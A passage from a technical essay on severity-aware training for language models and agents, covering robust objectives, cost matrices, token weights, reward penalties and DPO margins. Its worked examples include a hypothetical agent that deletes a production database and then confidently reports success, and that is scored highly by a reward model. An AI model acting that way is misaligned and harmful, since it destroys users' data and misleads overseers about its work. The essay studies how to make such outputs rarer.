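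A further theorem covers limited models and finite data. It assumes a differentiable loss and a model with a single numerical output ŷ, as in binary classification. Hu and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the robust objective, where its gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, whose derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat{y}} = h(\ell)\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{y}}$$

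Here h is a nonnegative, nondecreasing function that is not constant, and h(ℓ) is the worst-case weight of an example with loss ℓ.

For the KL objective, a short calculation gives the steeper loss for language models as well. Substituting the maximising weights into the objective turns it into

$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right)$$

At τ = 1 and with cross-entropy, exp(ℓ_i) is 1/p_i, where p_i is the probability of the target. KL-robust training therefore has the same solution as ordinary training with 1/p as the loss instead of −log p. Since 1/p cannot fall below 1, a perfect answer on D would lower the batch's total 1/p of 64.7 by 0.05, compared with 53.6 for a perfect answer on A.

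Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification a steeper loss mostly makes training more sensitive to outliers. They tested linear models on eight datasets, and on every one the robust classifier's error rate was higher than the ordinary one's, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. Their theorems concern which label the classifier predicts, so they do not rule out gains in the loss itself, such as the lower perplexity that Oren and colleagues obtained.

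### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

Robust training does limit harm if it makes the worst-case loss very small. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most −ln p. If the target is harmless and no other output has a severity above s_max, then

$$H \le s_{\max}(1 - p) \le s_{\max}\,\ell$$

This bound is looser than the one with 1 − exp(−ℓ), but it is proportional to the loss and therefore carries over to averages. For every distribution q in the uncertainty set,

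$$\mathbb{E}_q[H] \le s_{\max}\, \mathbb{E}_q[\ell] \le s_{\max} \sup_{q' \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{q'}[\ell]$$

The worst-case loss limits the expected harm on every mixture of data in the set, while the average loss under ERM limits it only on the training mixture. This could be valuable for an agent whose mix of tasks changes from week to week.

The difficulty is that the worst-case loss must now stay below about 0.001 to keep the expected harm below one unit at a severity of 1,000. For the batch, CVaR over the worst quarter is 4.0, so the bound is 4,000 units, four times the largest harm that any output in the batch can do.

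The loss in the bound is also the total for a whole output, so a loss of 0.001 on a 200-token answer averages 0.000005 per token. The review model of Oren and colleagues had a perplexity of 32, which is a mean loss of about 3.5 per token. Tool calls are far more predictable than restaurant reviews, and current models are much better than those of 2019, but the gap is still enormous.

Some of the loss comes from variation among equally correct outputs. If engineers list a folder with one command half the time and an equivalent command the other half, the best possible model has an average loss of 0.693. The bound would then allow up to 693 units of harm, even though the model causes none. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short outputs with a single correct form, such as a choice between "staging" and "production".

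The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks of a kind that never occurs in the training data, because an f-divergence set cannot include them. The deletion in D is a possible model output, not a training example, so reweighting the batch cannot put weight on it directly. Adding the deletion to the dataset as a target would be worse, because giving it more weight would teach the model to delete.

### Weight on hard topics

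In the batch, most of the weight that D loses goes to the mislabeled example, and some goes to the poem. Researchers working on robust training found both problems early.

Oren and colleagues' method, topic CVaR, reweights whole topics so that a few strange, hard-to-predict sentences cannot get all the weight. They sorted the training sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. During training, topic CVaR keeps a running average of the loss on each topic. It assigns weights starting with the highest-loss topic, giving each topic up to 1/α times its share of the data, until the weights add up to one.

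They also changed the loss. Cross-entropy is high on long news stories even for an excellent model, so they subtracted the loss of the best possible model for the topic. For a sentence x in topic z, the *baselined loss* is

$$\ell_{\text{base}}(x, z; \theta) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

A model's excess loss on a text is the text's log probability under its topic's true distribution minus its log probability under the model. Averaged over a topic, this is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is zero when the model has nothing left to learn. The true distribution is unknown, so the average of the first term was estimated with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. The estimates only have to be right up to a constant that all topics share.

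Both changes mattered. Without topics, perplexity on reviews rose above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, and the model did worse on reviews as their share of the data fell. The full method produced the gain of 5.5 points on reviews, and a gain of about 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, a source not in the training data. It was unstable at small α, so the researchers never trained with α below 0.2, and they gave every topic at least a tenth of its ordinary weight. This minimum weight may be the most useful part of the design for low-loss harm, because it keeps every topic in training.

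However, the baseline would do little for D. Suppose the best possible loss on the poem is 1.9, so its baselined loss is 0.1, and the other losses stay the same. D's KL weight then rises from 0.016 to 0.018. Nearly all the weight taken from the poem goes to A, because a baseline for a whole topic cannot show that one label is wrong.

Baselining improves the bound on harm. Suppose the data never contain a harmful answer to some prompt, and the model gives harmful answers a total probability of ε. Grouping the answers into "harmful" and "harmless" cannot increase the KL divergence between the data and the model, and after grouping, the divergence is −ln(1 − ε), which is at least ε. The expected harm is therefore at most s_max times the baselined loss on that prompt. For the two equivalent commands that list a folder, the bound falls from 693 to zero when the model divides its probability evenly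 between them. But to use this bound at a severity of 1,000, a developer would need to estimate the baseline to within about 0.001, and a bigram model is much too crude for that.

The effects on individual sentences did not follow severity either. When Oren and colleagues compared the two models on Yelp reviews, the topic CVaR model gave higher probabilities to stock remarks about food and service, while the ordinarily trained model gave higher probabilities to sentences about locations and accidents, including one about a leg injury that ended in a rescue.

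### Weight on wrong labels

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied mislabelled examples such as A. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that robust training was unstable and less accurate than ERM. To test whether outliers were responsible, they trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Robust training on the remaining data was stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20% of the labels, robust training deteriorated badly, while ERM hardly changed.

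Their remedy is to discard the small fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and apply the robust objective to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs) and CivilComments (recognising toxic comments). The table gives the accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
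| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On CelebA, they also measured how much average accuracy varied between epochs. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points for CVaR and 4.0 for the corrected version, which discarded 1% of each batch. For ERM, it was 0.7.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works without subgroup labels, the case it is meant for, because the researchers used such labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the final model. They call selection without labels an open problem. Plain CVaR also improved accuracy on CelebA's worst subgroup but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. It must have misclassified many easy photographs that ERM classified correctly, and in a system that acts on its outputs, errors on some easy cases may be dangerous.

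Applying the same filter to the batch of four would discard A. KL weighting on the other three examples then gives D a weight of 0.10, which is six times its earlier weight but still less than the one third that ERM would give it. CVaR over the worst third gives D no weight and puts all of it on the poem. The filter can also discard the wrong example. If the model gave the safe command in D a probability of only 0.018, the loss would be 4.0 and the expected harm about 982 units, but the filter could not distinguish it from a mislabelled chat answer.

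Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that f-divergence uncertainty sets, including the one behind CVaR, can amplify outliers, and that combining them with protection against outliers may be counterproductive. They instead define the uncertainty set with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. They also distinguish corruption of the training data from later changes in the data the model is used on. If an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the training examples, their algorithm approximates the solution for the clean data with an error proportional to √ε. Reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% would therefore halve the error in the guarantee.

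The result holds for generalised linear models with convex losses of bounded slope, on data with bounded covariance, so it does not cover language models. A Wasserstein set can include points absent from the training data, which an f-divergence set cannot. But it selects them by distance and loss, and a harmless case may be only a small distance from a catastrophic one.

### Worst-case rewards

When the training signal is a reward, CVaR can work on the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* recounts, Chaudhary and colleagues introduced a risk-averse version in 2024. For each prompt x, it maximises the average over the worst fraction α of answers:

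$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x, Y)\big)\right], \qquad Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here π is the language model, Y is an answer sampled from it, and G is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because the model generates the answers, the worst fraction can include the deletion in D if the model samples it, whereas a weighting over a fixed dataset cannot include it.

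The protection depends on how the reward model ranks the answers. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a login and produces three kinds of answer, and the reward model scores only the agent's final report.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe repair, clear report | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Safe repair, clumsy report | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Database deleted, confident report of success | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1,000 |

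At α = 0.1, the worst tenth contains only the clumsy reports, and CVaR is 0.2. If training turned every clumsy answer into a deletion, CVaR would rise to 0.9 and the expected harm would triple from 50 to 150 units. If the reward model gave deletions a reward of 0, they would make up half of the worst tenth, and training would strongly discourage them. CVaR therefore protects against harm only if the reward model scores harmful outputs lowest.

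The method seems to work when the scores track harm. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results mainly for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with further tests on larger ones. In one task, the model continues prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a classifier estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic. The average over the worst fifth of continuations was 0.46 for the untrained model, 0.29 after risk-averse training with α = 0.9, and 0.105 with α = 0.1. On another task, which rewards positive film reviews, concentrating on the tail lowered the average score over the worst 80% of reviews from 0.89 with α = 0.9 to 0.79 with α = 0.1, although the scores varied widely between runs.

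The paper contributes a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution without retraining. On the toxicity task, it came within 0.004 of models trained separately for each level of risk. The main measurements come from learned reward and cost models, which the paper describes as imperfect stand-ins for human judgement. As a check, a separate language model rated the safety of the answers, and its ratings broadly matched the ranking of the methods. Neither the cost models nor the language model measured the damage an answer would do if someone acted on it.

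An error in the reward model also counts for more in the tail. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that gets one comparison per episode, while an adversary may flip up to C of the labels over K episodes. They point out that CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by as much as 1/α, and with it any error in that outcome's reward. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which its reward estimate is uncertain. They bound its regret, which is its total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best strategy. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the bound is

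$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

Here d is the number of reward features, and κ describes how strongly the comparisons depend on differences in reward. Moving from the average (α = 1) to the worst tenth (α = 0.1) multiplies the part of the bound due to ordinary uncertainty by about 3.2 and the part due to flipped labels by 10. The analysis assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, which isn't true of reward models for text, and an upper bound need not describe typical performance. Still, the result suggests that a developer who trains on the tail needs more reliable labels there, and mislabelled catastrophes would do the most damage.

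### Groups and harm as the worst case

A defender of robust training could reply that the developer chooses which possibilities the worst case covers. Hu and colleagues propose that users divide the data into groups and let only the groups' proportions change. A user could define these groups by type of harm, for instance by putting all commands that can delete data into one group.

Grouping worked well in experiments that used classes and subclasses as groups. On a dataset of printed capital letters, error under the worst shift in class proportions was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for robust training on single examples and 22.5% for robust training on groups. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% under ERM to 19.3% with groups.

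Groups prevent a single bad label from taking all the weight and good chat answers from hiding poor performance on dangerous commands. But they help only when the dangerous group also has a high loss. If A, B and C form one group and D another, the average losses are 2.17 and 0.051. KL weights at a temperature of 1 give D 0.039, which is more than 0.016 but still far below 0.25.

The formula that Hu and colleagues derive for one type of divergence makes the limitation clear. For a moderately sized uncertainty set, the worst-case risk over groups is

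$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_{z} p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)^2}$$

where R_z is the risk in group z, p(z) is the group's share of the data and δ is the size of the set. The second term penalises differences between groups, so the objective favours equal error rates. A company would want far fewer errors on commands that delete data than on small talk. It could divide each group's loss by the loss it is willing to tolerate, but a tolerance of 0.001 has the same effect as multiplying the loss by 1,000, which is a severity weight.

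A more direct approach is to have the inner maximisation maximise expected harm instead of loss. The weights are then proportional to exp(H/τ), with the temperature τ now in units of harm. At τ = 20, D's weight in the batch is 0.80.

The guarantee depends on the outer step. If training applies these weights to the cross-entropy, the inner and outer steps optimize different quantities, and the result no longer minimizes any worst case. If both steps use expected harm, the guarantee covers harm, but the program must estimate the probability and severity of outputs that never appear in the dataset.

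Both versions need a severity for each case, and they are as sensitive to errors in those severities as ordinary DRO is to wrong labels. If a rater mistakenly entered 1,000 for C, the routine answer, C's apparent expected harm would be 393 units. At the same temperature, C would get practically all the weight and D would again get almost none.

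## Building severity into the objective

Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with mistakes of unequal severity. Its standard method leaves the training loss unchanged and weighs severity when the system makes a decision. This suits a classifier with accurate probabilities, but it is harder to apply to a language model that generates text by sampling. Developers can also build severity into training, as a weight on examples or tokens, a penalty in a reward, or a margin in a preference loss.

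### Cost matrices and decision thresholds

A cost matrix lists what each decision costs under each possible state of the world. If C(i, j) is the cost of choosing i when j is true, then the best decision for an input x, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is the i that minimises the expected cost

$$\sum_{j} P(j \mid x)\, C(i, j)$$

Suppose an agent can either run a command or ask the operator first. The costs below are invented and use the same unit as the batch of four.

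| Decision | Command is safe | Command is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the command is destructive, running it has an expected cost of 1,000p and asking costs 1. For any two-by-two matrix of this kind, asking is the better choice once p reaches the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{C(\text{ask, safe}) - C(\text{run, safe})}{C(\text{ask, safe}) - C(\text{run, safe}) + C(\text{run, destructive}) - C(\text{ask, destructive})} = \frac{1}{1 + 999} = 0.001$$

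An agent that is 99% sure the command is safe should therefore still ask. A classifier that picks the more probable class uses a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

The costs may differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, the bank loses x dollars by approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars and earns 0.02x by approving a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%.

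Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A published matrix for a German credit dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. In this case the error leaves the decision threshold unchanged at one in six, but it distorts the totals a developer would use to compare the overall harm of two systems.

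### Costs at decision time or in training

Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. This is the strongest objection to changing the loss at all, and it rests on a property of cross-entropy. If the true probability of answer y is q(y) and the model gives it p(y), the average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

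The first term does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals q. The loss is therefore lowest when the probabilities are correct, and the decision rule needs only correct probabilities and the costs.

Weights that depend on the answer spoil those probabilities. If each answer y has a weight w(y), the weighted loss is lowest at

$$p(y) = \frac{w(y)\,q(y)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,q(y')}$$

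In the earlier server example, the agent should restart the server in 60% of cases and ask the operator in the other 40%. A wrong restart does 1,000 units of harm, so suppose we weight the cases where asking is right by 1,000. The model would then give asking a probability of 0.9985. It would behave cautiously, but the actual probability that asking is right is 0.4, and a system that applied the cost matrix to the model's output would count the severity twice.

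Costs kept outside the model are also easier to change, as Perello Nieto points out in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*. After Railway's 48-hour delay made deletions less severe, an operator could have updated a cost table the same day, but a model trained with the old severities would have needed more training.

In theory the two approaches can produce the same decisions. Elkan proves that a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will act as if its threshold were p* if the developer multiplies the number of negative examples by p*/(1 − p*). For the agent above, this means keeping one safe command in 999, or giving each destructive command 999 times the weight. He also argues that this rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

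The objection is weaker when the model is wrong. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares fitting a model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy, with choosing the parameters whose decisions give the lowest average loss on the data. It evaluates both by regret, the extra decision loss compared with the best possible decision. Maximum likelihood gives a better distribution of regret, including a lower mean, if the true distribution belongs to the model family and data are plentiful, but training on decision loss does better if the true distribution lies outside the family.

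No real model is exactly right, and that result left open how wrong a model must be before training on cost does better than maximum likelihood. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximum likelihood can keep its advantage when the model is nearly right, and that training on cost makes large regrets rarer when the model is wrong enough. The theorems cover parametric models with a known cost function, so they do not settle the question for language models.

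A model with limited capacity can need severity weights during training. Suppose a small model has room for only one of two rules. One rule would lower the loss by 0.1 on each of 990 chat answers, a total of 99. The other distinguishes "staging" from "production" and would lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.010 on each of ten commands, a total of 6.8. Ordinary training selects the chat rule. The model then gives "staging" and "production" a probability of 0.5 each, and a cost matrix applied afterward can at best make the agent ask every time. If the commands are weighted by more than about 15, training selects the rule that distinguishes them.

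The review *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that small prediction errors can cause large decision errors. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) constructs problems where predicting first and deciding afterwards is optimal, and others where it is arbitrarily worse than end-to-end training. One reason is that a developer who predicts first must choose in advance what to predict. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 5% chance of losing a database and a 5% chance of losing its backup. The chance of losing both is 0.25% if the losses are independent, but 5% if the backup is in the same volume, as it was at PocketOS. A developer who has only the two separate predictions cannot tell which case applies.

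Language models raise a further difficulty because the probabilities in Elkan's rule concern which state of the world is true, whereas a language model's probabilities concern which text comes next. If engineers deleted the database in 5% of the situations recorded in a log, sampling from a model with perfect probabilities would produce the deletion 5% of the time, regardless of how harmful it would be. Always taking the most probable output doesn't generally solve this, because it treats every mistake as equally severe.

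A developer can add a cost rule, for instance by sampling several commands, estimating the expected cost of each and running the one with the lowest. This requires estimates of the costs as well as the probabilities. Elkan's newsletter post *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes joint work with Bianca Zadrozny on systems that must learn to estimate both for new examples, where neither is known. Checking expected costs this way seems feasible for a short list of possible tool calls, and is probably the first thing to try. For long answers, there are too many candidates to compare, and any check will miss some dangerous outputs, so it still helps if training has made them rare.

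### Weights on examples

The simplest way to include severity in training is to multiply each example's loss by a severity weight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i$$

If the weight is the severity s of a wrong output, the tool call in example D has a weighted loss of 51.3, compared with 6.5 for the other three examples together. For a single-token target with probability p, the weight changes the magnitude of the gradient on the target's logit from 1 − p to s(1 − p). This equals the expected harm when the target is harmless and all wrong outputs are equally severe.

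Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, used such weights to train models that answer patients' questions. A classifier reads each complaint and estimates the probabilities that it is non-critical, neutral or critical. The weight on the whole answer is

$$w = \alpha\, p_{\text{non-critical}} + \beta\, p_{\text{neutral}} + \gamma\, p_{\text{critical}}$$

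The strongest setting has α = 0.25, β = 1 and γ = 1.75, so a certainly critical complaint would count seven times as much as a certainly non-critical one. The actual weights can be much closer together because the classifier is unsure. For a question about a lump in the neck, it gives 36% to "critical" and 32% to each of the other two classes, so the weight is 1.03. For a gum problem caused by tooth decay, it gives 28% to "critical", and the weight is 0.93. The first complaint therefore counts only about 1.1 times as much as the second.

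An example's weight in the loss must reflect the damage that getting it wrong would cause, not how dangerous its text looks. If the training target is a harmful deletion, a large weight only makes the model learn to produce that deletion faster.

Weighting an example also multiplies the push against every wrong output for its prompt by the same factor. Cross-entropy pushed a harmless command with a probability of 0.049 down 49 times as hard as a deletion with a probability of 0.001, and a weight of 1,000 leaves that ratio unchanged.

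### Weights on tokens

A developer can also weight individual tokens. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, did this for air traffic control, where a wrong altitude matters more than a wrong courtesy. Their loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{t} w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

where the sums run over the tokens the model is supposed to produce. Tokens that state an altitude, heading, runway or aircraft callsign get larger weights, which the team based on ratings from air traffic controllers.

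Weighting tokens solves the problem of dilution in long answers. In the earlier answer of 200 tokens, the mean loss rose by only 7% when the probability of the decisive token fell from 0.99 to 0.5. With a weight of 100 on that token and 1 on the rest, it rises from

$$\frac{199 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.010}{299} = 0.037 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{199 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.693}{299} = 0.265$$

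or about sevenfold. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, only their ratios matter. If a program normalises each answer separately and gives every token in a dangerous answer a weight of 10, the weights cancel.

Some training losses weight tokens unevenly for reasons other than the severity of harm. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library for training agents. The library gives tool calls a weight of 2, the agent's reasoning and other text a weight of 1, and the results that tools return a weight of 0. In an output with 190 tokens of reasoning and a ten-token call, this raises the call's share of the total weight from 5% to 9.5%. The stated reason for the double weight is that a malformed tool call is a harder failure than imprecise prose, since a program can't run a call with a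 missing bracket. A web search and a deletion both get a weight of 2, regardless of how much harm each could do.

Critical token fine-tuning looks for decisive tokens directly. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, start with mathematics problems that a model has solved correctly. At each position in the solution, they replace the token with the model's next most probable alternatives, two of them in the main experiments, and let the model finish the solution from there. If every alternative leads to a wrong answer, the token is critical and gets a weight of 1. All other tokens get 0. Formally,

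$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every alternative at position } t \text{ leads to a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average cross-entropy over the tokens with c_t = 1, which the team puts at less than 12% of the total.

Averaged over eleven mathematics benchmarks, training on the critical tokens beat ordinary fine-tuning for all five models tested, by 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The researchers also trained on an equal share of tokens chosen for their high entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 52.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 55.4% with the high-entropy tokens and 59.2% with the critical ones. In mathematics, at least, substitution identified the tokens that matter better than the model's uncertainty did.

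The method measures whether the answer is correct, not whether an error would do harm. A developer could adapt it by running each alternative command in an isolated test system and recording the damage. The rule for combining alternatives would also have to change, so that the worst alternative decides whether a token is critical. Suppose the correct word is "staging", and the alternatives are "test", which works equally well, and "production", which destroys customer data. Ruan and colleagues' rule would not treat the token as critical, because "test" succeeds. Testing only two alternatives could also miss a catastrophic one whose probability is 0.001.

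### Penalties in a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a severity penalty from the reward for each output:

$$r_\lambda(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Averaged over the model's own outputs, this is the expected reward minus λ times the expected harm.

Unlike a weight on examples, the penalty can distinguish between wrong outputs. When the output is a single token, the derivative of the expected harm H with respect to the logit of token k is

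$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(s_k - H)$$

In the earlier example, the harmless command has probability 0.049 and the deletion has probability 0.001. If the deletion has a severity of 1,000 and everything else has a severity of 0, the expected harm is 1, and the derivative is 0.999 for the deletion and −0.049 for the harmless command. Reducing expected harm therefore pushes the deletion down strongly and lets the harmless command rise slightly, which reverses the priorities under cross-entropy.

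A penalty could also correct the ranking of the three answers in the login example, where the reward model gave 0.9 to a deletion with a confident report and 0.2 to a safe repair with a clumsy report. At λ = 0.001, the penalty lowers the deletion's reward to −0.1, the lowest of the three, so training on the tail now discourages it.

But λ determines how much harm a successful task can offset. At λ = 0.001, one fully successful task offsets one deleted database. An agent that always earns a reward of 1 but deletes the database 5% of the time would average 1 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.95, higher than a cautious agent that earns 0.9 and deletes nothing. The cautious agent scores higher only if λ is above 0.002.

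Training estimates these averages from samples, so a penalty has a direct effect only when the harmful output is sampled. If the model samples eight answers to a prompt and each has a 5% chance of being a deletion, at least one deletion appears about a third of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, one appears less than 1% of the time. Training may therefore never penalize a rare catastrophic output, however large the penalty is.

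### Severity margins in DPO

In direct preference optimisation, a severity margin m requires a larger gap between the preferred and the rejected answer when the rejected one is more severe:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-(\Delta - m)}\right)$$

The gap Δ is the same as before and already includes the scaling constant β. With a margin of 3, the loss at a gap of 3 rises from 0.049 to 0.693, and the model must reach a gap of 6 to bring it back to 0.049.

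*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) trains a model to describe images, using a margin that depends on the severity of invented details, from 1 to 3. The margin is m = βλs̄, where s̄ is the severity divided by 3, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. For the most severe errors, the margin is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, which raises the gradient at a gap of zero from 0.5 to 0.5125, or by 2.5%. For the mildest errors, the margin is 0.017, so the gradient at that gap is less than 2% larger for the most severe errors than for the mildest.

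The margin is so small because the formula multiplies λ by β. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, put theirs outside that multiplication. They train a model to follow the more trusted of two conflicting instructions, with five levels of trust from the platform's own rules (level 0) down to data and tool outputs (level 4). If the rejected answer obeys level j and violates the more trusted level i, the margin in their main version is

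$$m = 0.3 \times (j - i) \times (4 - i)$$

The margin is 0.3 when a tool output overrides a user and 4.8 when it overrides the platform. These numbers come from the ranking of the instructions, not from an estimate of damage.

The table compares the magnitude of the gradient with respect to Δ.

| Margin | Gap of 0 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| 0.05, the largest of Alqahtani and colleagues | 0.513 | 0.050 |
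| 0.3, the smallest of Bolliger and Jäger | 0.574 | 0.063 |
| 4.8, the largest of Bolliger and Jäger | 0.992 | 0.858 |

At a gap of 3, the largest margin makes the gradient about 18 times as strong as it would be without one. But the gradient can never exceed 1, so at a gap of zero no margin can more than double it. This limit makes a margin less sensitive than a weight to a wildly wrong severity rating, but it also prevents a margin from making one pair count 1,000 times as much as another that the model has not yet learned to separate.

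Neither version stops the model from widening the gap by making the preferred answer more probable and leaving the rejected one as it was. Alqahtani and colleagues also tested an earlier method, HSA-DPO, that multiplies the rejected answer's term by a severity score w:

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - w \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

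With β = 0.1 and w = 3, lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by 10 produces a gap of 3, whereas ordinary DPO would need to lower it by 30. The weight increases the training pressure to make the severe answer improbable, although raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 30 could still produce the same gap.

### Robust objectives on severity-weighted loss

A robust objective can use any cost in place of the loss. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023) write the problem as minimising the worst-case average of a known cost function, which could be severity times loss. (Their own "cost-aware" method does something else: it uses the cost function to shape the uncertainty set, so that the worst case is less pessimistic.) With severity times loss, the KL weights become

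$$q_i = \frac{\exp(s_i \ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j \ell_j/\tau)}$$

In the batch of four, the tool call (D) has a loss of 0.051, and the mislabelled chat answer has a loss of 4.0 and a severity of 1. D's product of severity and loss is therefore larger than the chat answer's only if D's severity is above 4.0/0.051, or about 78. The table keeps the other severities and τ at 1.

| Severity of D | D's share of the weighted loss | D's KL weight |
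|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 78 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 150 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

D already has the greatest expected harm in the batch at a severity of 20, but severity times loss ranks A first until D's severity reaches 78. This is because cross-entropy grows without limit as the target becomes improbable, whereas the probability of a wrong output cannot exceed 1. A's loss is 4.0, about four times its expected harm, while D's severity times loss is only slightly above its expected harm.

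The KL weights are also very sensitive to severity. Raising D's severity from 60 to 100 increases its share of the weight from a quarter to nearly three quarters, and two careful raters could easily disagree by that much. Under the plain weighted average, the same change raises D's share of the loss only from 0.32 to 0.44. A higher temperature makes the KL weights less sensitive.

In return, the worst-case value bounds harm much more tightly. For the batch with D at 1,000, CVaR over the worst quarter now bounds the expected harm at 51.3 units, close to D's actual 50, instead of at 4,000.

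A wide range of severities does make statistical guarantees expensive. One bound that Schuurmans and Patrinos consider adds a safety allowance to the average cost in the data, equal to the range of possible costs times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With harms between 0 and 1,000, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 12 units. Reducing it to one unit would take about 1.5 million examples. The two researchers prefer a sharper bound, partly because this one is so conservative on small samples.

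Even if the severity values are perfectly accurate, a developer must still choose between minimizing average harm and minimizing tail harm, and these goals can favor different systems. For example, one system might make an error of severity 1 in 10% of its outputs, while another makes an error of severity 50 in 0.1% of them.

| System | Mean harm | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% errors of severity 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
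| 0.1% errors of severity 50 | 0.05 | 5 |

The first system's worst 1% of outputs are all errors of severity 1. In the second system's worst 1%, a tenth of the outputs have severity 50 and the rest are harmless. The second system has half the average harm, but the mean severity of its worst 1% is five times as high. The first system has the lower CVaR when α is below 5%, and the second does when α is above 5%.

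Average harm is the natural objective for a company that can absorb each loss, because harms add up over many outputs. A small firm that would not survive a single deleted database has reason to accept more minor errors to lower the risk of losing one.

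## What severity-weighted training has achieved

Experiments with severity weights have had mixed results. The largest reported gain comes from air traffic control, but the weighted model also trained for longer than the unweighted one. Two studies of preference training changed only the severity term. One found a small gain in accuracy and far fewer needless refusals, while the other found almost no difference. In a study of tool calls, objectives that discouraged unwanted calls did no better than further training on good examples.

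### Air traffic instructions

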